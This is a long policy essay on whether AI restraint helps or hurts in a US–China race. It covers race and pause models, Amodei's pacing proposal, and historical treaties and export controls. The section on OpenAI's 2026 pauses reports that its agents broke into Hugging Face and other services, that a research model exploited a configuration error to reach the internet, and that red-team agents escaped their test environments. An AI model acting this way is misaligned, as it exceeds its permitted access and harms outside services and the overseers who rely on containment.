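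Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. Suppose the leader is 30 steps ahead and the follower takes 5 steps a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that speed it would cover the gap in six months. But if the leader halts, diffusion adds only 2 steps a month once the gap is down to 15, and almost nothing at the end. The follower actually needs

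T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 4/30) and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start (here 4). That comes to about 12 months, twice the original lag.

In Gan's full calibration, where computing power also grows, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and catching up again takes 12 months. But the 12 months is an input taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts America's lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked out how much diffusion would have to contribute for such estimates to be consistent. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

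If diffusion matters this much, restraint by the leader slows the follower too. In the example, the follower's speed drops from 5 steps a month towards 1. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason for American restraint, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Beijing could still respond by putting more money into its own research. Gan's model doesn't test this, because its follower keeps to a fixed research programme whatever the leader does.

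A leader can also slow down for much longer than it can stop. It stays in front as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the leader could cut the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 50% to 0.85%, take 47 months instead of 18, and still narrowly finish first.

### Rules that raise the total risk

Gan also calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. A leader at full speed with no rival would have a 75% chance of causing one, again based on the AI Futures Project's judgment. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which a full-speed leader crosses in about three months. Safety research makes every later stage less dangerous, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

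The table shows the total risk when the follower races throughout. In the middle column, the danger ends as soon as one country reaches the top of the range, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. In the last column, the danger continues until both countries reach the top.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
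| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

If the leader pauses and only serves customers, it loses its lead, but the total risk falls from 80% to 71%. Even in a model built around a foreign race, a leader can therefore fall behind without making the world more dangerous.

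The ceiling and the rule about older models raise the risk in the middle column. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But both restrictions let the leader move quickly while its models are fairly weak and slow it down once the models are strong. The follower then catches up at the most dangerous stage, and two highly capable programmes run side by side for longer. Under the ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% to 47%. The follower never speeds up in response, so all the added risk comes from the timing of the leader's slowdown.

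This result is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed both rules and would rather slow down late, when stronger models can help with safety research and each extra month is worth more. However, Gan's ceiling is fixed, while the project's would loosen if China accelerated. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that whoever finishes first ends the danger, which makes finishing quickly more valuable. In the last column, the ceiling makes no difference and the rule about older models lowers the risk slightly.

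### How long both sides would keep a pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind unless the other cheats. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1 if they race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side doesn't respond in time. If the other side does catch it in time, the race resumes. With a chance p of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

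so p must be at least 32%.

How much monitoring this takes depends on how long a cheating country would need to catch up with the halted leader. Inspectors must find a cheat that needs six months twice as fast as one that needs 12. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, that limit covers enough monitoring only if a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

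That time shrinks during the pause even if everybody complies. Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips and that their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. The follower would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The time needed drops below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and from then on the pause is not worth the monitoring it requires.

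In Gan's model, the pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. The model stops there because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the planned pause ends at 36 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to start the pause. Racing remains a stable outcome even in the favourable cases. The model shows that two rivals could keep a pause, but it does not predict that they would.

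Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind them. They also imply a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, compared with 80% in the rest of the model. With the figures used in the rest of the model, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to respond to cheating is not credible. A pause is then possible only from about the sixth month to the tenth. A rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

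The model includes the resources that monitoring uses, but not the risk that inspections can help an enemy attack, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. Including that risk would shorten the pause or prevent it. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement has the United States and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months.

### When speed is worth the risk

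Safety rules can also do harm by delaying something useful. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine when this happens. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

Developers in the model compete in pairs over many rounds, with a large prize at the end. A careful developer pays for safety and moves at speed 1. A careless one doesn't, and moves at a higher speed s, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. A third type starts out careful and then copies its opponent's choice from the previous round.

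Suppose the race is short, so that the final prize matters much more than the earnings along the way. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive s times as fast but a share p of them are lost. Developers as a group do better with care when s × (1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

But each developer may still prefer to be careless. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful opponent and half of it against another careless one, which makes one and a half prizes. A careful developer gets half a prize against its own kind and nothing against the careless. Care therefore spreads only if 1/2 is more than 3/2 × s × (1 − p), or

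p > 1 − 1/(3s)

| Speed of a careless developer | Carelessness pays for the group | A rule helps | Developers are careful anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Risk below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 1.5 | Risk below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 3 | Risk below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

When risks are high, a rule is unnecessary because developers take care to protect themselves. When risks are low, a rule slows developers down even though their speed would have benefited the group. At intermediate risks, developers would all be better off being careful, but competition pushes them to cut corners even without any restriction. If a rule binds all of them, no developer loses the race because of it.

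In a long race the final prize matters less. A prize of 10,000 points spread over a million rounds is worth a hundredth of a point per round, while developers can earn up to 4 points per round along the way. Careful developers then do well if setbacks are common enough, or if inspectors catch careless work often enough. When the risk is low, Han and colleagues would encourage developers to take more risk.

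The model's weakness is that it counts only the competitors' losses. At a speed of 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking in the model. That might be reasonable for a start-up whose product could fail, but not when the disaster would kill people outside the race. Han and colleagues also test versions in which the competitors share the damage, and get similar results, but these versions still leave out outsiders' losses. Including those losses would shrink the range in which carelessness is worthwhile.

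Real rules also bind only some competitors. An American law can settle the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as the model describes while leaving Chinese developers free. Regulators also rarely know p. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that penalizing all unsafe behavior also suppresses worthwhile speed. Penalizing only developers who break a voluntary commitment largely avoids this, which limits the damage when regulators guess wrong.

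### Protecting the winner's model

Better protection of model weights doesn't slow anyone down, but it might still encourage racing. If a rival can steal a model within weeks of its completion, the winner's advantage is brief and the loser hasn't lost much. Good security makes the advantage last, so each state has more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing. Both may therefore give up more safety for speed.

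This is plausible, and it works the same way as higher enmity in the race models. But security also gives the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. The model probably overstates the benefit, because its countries don't race harder when winning becomes more valuable. Still, the incentive to race would have to be quite strong to cancel an 11-percentage-point drop in risk.

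The argument also assumes that the leader realises how easily others could steal its model, and so competes less hard. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, yet these companies have been competing hard. If they reached superhuman AI first with their present security, China might have it soon afterwards. The group suggests slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible, which could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. On that view, the response to worries about racing should include a slower pace as well as better security, because security alone gives the leader time that it may not use.

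### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pause followed the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also broke into four other services. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

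OpenAI described the burden of these measures as considerable. The security work had delayed its frontier research, and the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checked. OpenAI accepted these burdens of restraint for its own reasons, and no law required them.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents escaped their test environments through previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training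 after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the tests also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, so the pause benefited people outside the company too.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, and OpenAI never halted completely. In Gan, a leader that halts can stay ahead for a year, so the pauses covered only 7% of that time. They were too short to show whether a long pause would make the United States lose its lead over China. A few weeks could matter more among American companies, because they may be only weeks apart.

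No developer appears to have announced speeding up or slowing down because of either pause. A competitor could have done so quietly, but companies plan large training runs months ahead and would struggle to bring one forward in two weeks. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview lasted longer, but it can't settle the second claim either, because the model would have alarmed Chinese officials whatever the release policy.

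### Amodei's plan and the replies

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". As the AI Futures Project quotes the letter, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and did not ask the United States to slow down alone.

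Amodei proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. A second year would probably require China's cooperation.

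The plan made that cooperation harder to get. Amodei insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed limits on its access to chips and chip-making machines as well as action against distillation. An American reader might see these measures as making restraint feasible, but a Chinese reader would see a plan that combines restraint with denying China technology.

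Other companies accepted the first step more readily than the rest of the plan. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but admitting them doesn't itself slow development.

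Washington and Beijing both rejected the plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and the Global Times as calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither reply is evidence that restraint speeds up a rival. Trump had opposed AI rules since taking office, and the Global Times objected to China being held back. Later that month the two governments agreed to continue their talks on AI.

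Some critics distrusted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown that leading companies negotiate among themselves could protect whoever is ahead, which is a good reason to involve a public authority. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

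In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi criticizes Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier so that others will notice its example and the industry will improve. Zvi argues that this pushes competitors to develop AI faster as well as more carefully. If Zvi is right, a company can restrain itself in some ways and still speed up the race, but the cause is its presence at the frontier rather than its safety measures.

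### The race as an argument against rules

The opposing view is that talk of a race does more damage than restraint. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) documents how American politicians and companies use the fear of China to defeat regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that America should out-innovate China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also cited China. The House of Representatives passed the ban that same month, but it never became law. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them.

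The argument that restrictions at home help China is older than the current AI models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance contained the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. People use the same argument against antitrust action, reporting duties and a halt to training, so it helps to ask how much delay each would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* asks this about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Among other things, such bills make the largest companies disclose the documents that set out how their models should behave. A two-year halt could use up a six-month lead, but publishing a document the company already has can hardly do so.

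OpenAI's record fits this distinction. It opposed state rules in 2025 partly on security grounds, but a year later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, even though China was still only about half a year behind. Either OpenAI had exaggerated the harm such rules would do, or the break-ins by its agents had persuaded it that the rules were more valuable than it had thought.

Abiri also disputes the argument's premises, since an argument that serves a company's interests can still be correct. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a country can't keep a lead it gains by dropping safety rules. But a small lead is also easier to lose by slowing down, so this evidence supports both sides. The gap has since grown again, at least on SCSP's index. Abiri adds that good rules can encourage innovation. Much of the research behind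 that claim concerns environmental law, where firms have had decades to adapt, and it may not apply to a technology that changes every few months.

A more basic disagreement is about how much a lead matters. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If he is right, a country that slows down a little risks much less than the objection implies.

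China may also have given up some regulation to develop AI faster. Abiri's best example is its July 2023 rules for generative AI. The final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. China loosened these rules while American senators were considering licences of their own, but the United States had not yet restrained any developer, and the Chinese government had said it wanted to support its own industry. Abiri concedes that the evidence about that government's motives is circumstantial, because it deliberates in private.

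## What weapons treaties and technology controls of the past show

The AI controls of the 2020s are too recent to show their effects over decades, so both sides of the debate cite evidence from older technologies. Two treaties of 1972 restrained the states that signed them, one by banning biological weapons and the other by limiting missile defences. American laws on atomic secrets and encryption denied technology to others. Nuclear non-proliferation combined restraint and denial. Drawing a lesson for AI from any of these cases requires evidence that the restriction caused what followed and that the technology resembles AI enough for the result to carry over.

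### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the two countries removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

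The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. According to Leitenberg, its programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including seven or eight kept ready for a major war that could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Soviet Union hid part of the programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Western governments learned much of this only after the director of a Soviet institute defected in 1989.

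The dates don't support the claim that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention drove the Soviet weapons programme into secrecy. The programme began in 1928, and the decision to expand it preceded the signing. Leitenberg dates that decision to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, and *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places it between 1969 and 1971. The coming treaty could still have influenced the decision, because a secret weapon is more useful when rivals have given up theirs and stopped preparing for it. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet planners valued surprise, but he finds several other causes, including the fear of war with China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969.

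One cause was a campaign by Soviet scientists. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon. He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and had to answer colleagues who considered it useless in the nuclear age. The American decision to stop may have strengthened those colleagues' case, since the US government had said that biological weapons lacked military value.

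Soviet officials held different beliefs about whether the United States had stopped its work on biological weapons. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed them that the American work was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the tour was superficial. But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials had enough information to know that the Americans had stopped. Some of the distrust was therefore probably sincere, and some came from people who wanted the Soviet programme to continue.

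The United States also gave Moscow reasons for doubt. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the reports had not affected Moscow's decision to break the treaty. The party documents he obtained don't show whether he was right, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and don't mention the deception.

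American openness may have caused suspicion too. In 1970 a US Army journal led with an article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas observes that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant official approval, so Soviet readers may have assumed the same of the American one.

The treaty made an existing Soviet programme more secret, but it probably did not cause the Soviets to develop the weapons. According to Zilinskas, Soviet leaders classified biological weapons even more highly than nuclear weapons because the biological programme was about to become illegal. They had been secretive long before that. In 1938, the Kremlin considered it a gross indiscretion when the defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that the country was fully prepared to use bacteriological weapons if attacked with them. These conclusions about the treaty's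 effects are uncertain, since Russia still keeps the key documents secret and the scientists who have talked about the programme had not taken part in the decision.

Adding inspections to the treaty would not necessarily have solved the problem. In 1992 Russia promised to give American and British experts access to its military laboratories, then dragged out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign the treaty in 1972 if it had faced a similar demand.

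A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, so the closest AI equivalent to a bioweapons ban is a ban on dangerous uses that nobody can verify. A cap on the largest training runs is less comparable.

### Missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, less than seven weeks after the biological weapons treaty. The ABM Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. A country that could stop most of its enemy's missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so the enemy would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defensive bases, and the two governments later reduced this to one.

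The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not depend on goodwill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how officials with opposite aims came to support it. Diplomats in Washington thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted as few as possible. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wanted 12 American sites because he expected American electronics to produce a better system than the Soviet one. But in August 1969 the vice-president had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate to fund the first phase. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and he began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

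When Congress later seemed more generous, Laird's department asked for four American bases to one Soviet base. Nixon decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. Laird's side still got some of what it wanted, because the treaty allowed research and limited testing and let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of missile defence could treat the limit as temporary, while opponents hoped it would last.

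Neither country built a nationwide missile defence during the three decades that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was in force. The United States closed its only missile defence base in 1976, and the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite because a nationwide defence needs enormous radars, and the treaty prohibited interfering with the satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty therefore reduced secrecy, because it banned concealment and each side could see whether the other obeyed the ban.

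The effect of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is hard to judge. Congress might have stopped the American missile defence system without it, because the interceptors of the time were expensive and unreliable. The arms race also continued under the treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their missiles. But each side could be more confident that the other was not about to build a missile defence, which removed one reason for adding even more warheads. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament defended the treaty by arguing that it made deep cuts in missiles possible. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build new defences.

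The same Soviet leadership signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but largely kept the first and ignored the second. This can be explained by how easily violations could be seen, but not by a difference in trust. Satellites could find a giant radar but could not see inside a laboratory. Data centres for the largest training runs are more like the radars in this respect, though the computation on their chips is hidden much as the laboratory work was.

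Both treaties are also hard to treat as precedents because the weapons they limited had substitutes. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers could do without missile defences because they could deter an attack with their own missiles, and Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. A government that believes nothing can replace advanced AI would give up much more by limiting it.

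### Atomic energy after 1945

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it was considering how to stop other countries from making them without leaving itself exposed. The State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to study the problem. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously concluded that it would not be enough for nations to promise not to build bombs and for an international agency to inspect them.

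*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* begins with the technical obstacles to inspection. Civilian and military nuclear production share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to follow every stage from the mine onwards. They would also have to know as much as the people running the plant, because they could not search for a process they had never heard of. The report cites an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors.

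The consultants thought the human problems were even more serious. Talented scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. Foreigners with special privileges would question workers and look into industrial secrets, which Americans would probably resent as much as anyone. Above all, a nation that suspected another of cheating would have a strong incentive to start its own secret work.

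This is an early version of the argument that restrictions cause distrust, secrecy and racing, but the consultants used it to support a stricter rule. They wanted to hand the dangerous activities to an international authority and ban individual nations from carrying them out. This would make inspection easier than under the weaker system, because inspectors would not have to find out what a national enrichment plant was for if its existence was already a violation.

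Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a modified plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Under the plan, each side would have had to take a risk before the other met its commitments. The Soviet Union would have let in inspectors while America still had bombs, and the United States would have revealed technical information early in the negotiations. The committee that oversaw the consultants estimated that this information could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb project by as much as a year.

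The talks made no progress, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* treats that test as the effective end of any hope for a central atomic authority. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so the plan did not start the Soviet project. The plan never took effect, so it can't show how countries respond to a restriction. Its failure does suggest that restraint is hard to negotiate when one side is ahead and the other is already trying to catch up.

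The McMahon Act, a US law of August 1946, prohibited sharing nuclear information with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to develop the bomb during the war. The worst violations carried the death penalty. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even without the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the act took away the option of relying on a shared programme. Brown notes that British officials began contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, eleven months before the act. Prime Minister Clement Attlee already thought the bomb had transformed warfare. There is also some support for the view that being shut out led Britain to build the bomb. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), Attlee had been asking President Truman for cooperation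 since August 1945, and the American determination to guard the secret ended hopes of it.

Europe reacted to the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models much as Britain had reacted to the American restriction on nuclear cooperation. In both cases, plans for an independent capability predated the restriction. The British bomb did little harm to American security, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. Washington mainly lost influence over what Britain did next.

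### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 nations would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1968, and Israel probably had one. Since then India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their own, and South Africa has dismantled its arsenal.

The low number fits the view that restrictions worked. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, became tacit partners in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass on the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check civilian nuclear programmes.

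Kennedy was describing a possibility, though, and not every country that went without nuclear weapons did so because of the treaty. Many had no use for a bomb or could not afford one. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one but relied on American protection instead. Comparing nine with 25 therefore overstates what the treaty achieved. Still, few people in 1963 expected the number to grow so slowly, and it is hard to argue that the restrictions made matters worse overall.

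Supplier controls are a better test of denial. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their rules in 1978.

Pakistan is the best example of a nuclear programme that moved into secrecy. France had agreed to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium, then backed out in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan instead enriched uranium with centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from his work in the Netherlands and parts that front companies bought in Europe. Khan's black-market network, which existed partly because of export controls, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and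 North Korea.

Pakistan's leaders decided to pursue a bomb in 1972, before India's test and before the suppliers met. Khan began working on enrichment before France cancelled the plutonium plant. The controls are a better explanation for Pakistan's secret purchases of parts than for its desire for a weapon. Without controls, Pakistan could have bought some of the same equipment openly and perhaps finished sooner.

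South Korea responded differently. In the mid-1970s it was secretly exploring nuclear weapons while trying to buy a plutonium plant from France. The United States persuaded France and South Korea to drop the sale, and South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, so the United States could threaten to withdraw protection that mattered more than the plant. Denying a country technology seems to work better when that country also needs help from whoever is denying it, which is a reason not to expect the same result with China.

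The political scientist Jacques Hymans compared earlier and later nuclear weapons projects in *Botching the Bomb* (2012). All seven countries that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, and they needed about 17 years. Hymans mostly blames bad management by governments that bullied their own scientists, though the pattern would also fit controls slowing everyone down. R. Scott Kemp is also sceptical of controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that a small, competent team could build simple centrifuges without foreign help, so many countries went without a bomb because they did not want one badly enough.

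Denying countries technology probably delayed some of their programmes, and it made some of them more secret. For nuclear weapons, the trade-off looks worthwhile because a delay of several years gave governments time to change their minds or lose power. AI chip controls are more likely to cause a delay of months.

The countries that wrote the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their own weapons, and Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager point out that the great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out elsewhere. The treaty would be a useful model for an agreement in which the United States and China together kept dangerous AI systems from other states and from criminals. It offers much less guidance on how the two could limit each other.

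### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, United States law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. From 1992 it readily approved popular software with keys of up to 40 bits, so companies often made two versions of a program, a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

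Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that could try about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At the same speed it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds, while trying every 128-bit key, the length in the American versions of web browsers, would have taken about 10^20 years. The exported versions were therefore useless against anyone with a modest budget.

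Foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters later exported the code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers overseas scanned into computers.

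Some of those foreign products would have existed without the controls, because other countries had their own mathematicians and programmers and the growth of the internet would have created demand for encryption anyway. But others were clearly a response to the controls. In 1999, the American company RSA opened an Australian subsidiary to sell strong encryption developed outside the United States. In that case, the restriction moved work abroad without keeping the product from foreigners.

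In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most private customers after a single technical review. Industry had complained for years about lost sales, courts were considering whether computer code was protected speech, and foreign products had made the limits less useful. Intelligence agencies may have gained a good deal from the years of weak encryption, but they keep such successes secret, so outsiders can't measure the benefit.

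The controls also left a lasting security flaw. In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the rule, researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weak export versions of encryption and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. The attack, called FREAK, endangered Americans as well as foreigners. This is one of the clearer cases of a restriction increasing the risk to the people it was supposed to protect, though its main purpose was to help the government spy on foreigners, not to make computers safer.

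Past attempts to control encryption are a good guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall an open-weight model or a published training method. People could copy it faster than officials could act, and a rule would mostly bind law-abiding companies. The comparison fits chip controls poorly, because one programmer could write a strong encryption program on a home computer, while a new frontier model requires many advanced chips. CyberScoop likewise describes data and algorithms as practically impossible to control but notes that only a few companies make the necessary hardware.

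### How far the comparisons carry

The best-known cases overrepresent restrictions that backfired. A secret germ-weapons programme gives historians and journalists much more to write about than a country's quiet decision not to start one. Suppose that 4 out of 20 restrictions backfire, and that people hear about all 4 but only a quarter of the other 16. They would know of 8 cases, half of them failures, although the true failure rate is one in five.

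There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a treaty can be counted as a success when its violations haven't been discovered. In 1985 most people would have called the Biological Weapons Convention reasonably successful, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. A fair count would have to include both the successes that drew little attention and the failures that stayed hidden, and nobody has such a count.

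The technologies also differ from AI in ways that affect how people respond to a restriction.

| Technology | Who has led development | Civilian uses | What a copier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | States | Medicine and farming use the same techniques | Live cultures and trained staff |
| Missile defences | States | Very few | Large radars and interceptors |
| Nuclear weapons | States | Electricity and medicine | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
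| Encryption in the 1990s | Firms and individual programmers | Banking, shopping and private messages | A download |
| Frontier AI | Firms | Work of almost every kind | The weights, and chips to run them |

No past case matches AI in every respect. A model's weights can be copied as easily as an encryption program, but running a large model for many users takes hardware that a government can count. Restrictions on chips are therefore likely to work more like nuclear supplier controls, with delay and smuggling, while those on published models are likely to work more like the encryption rules.

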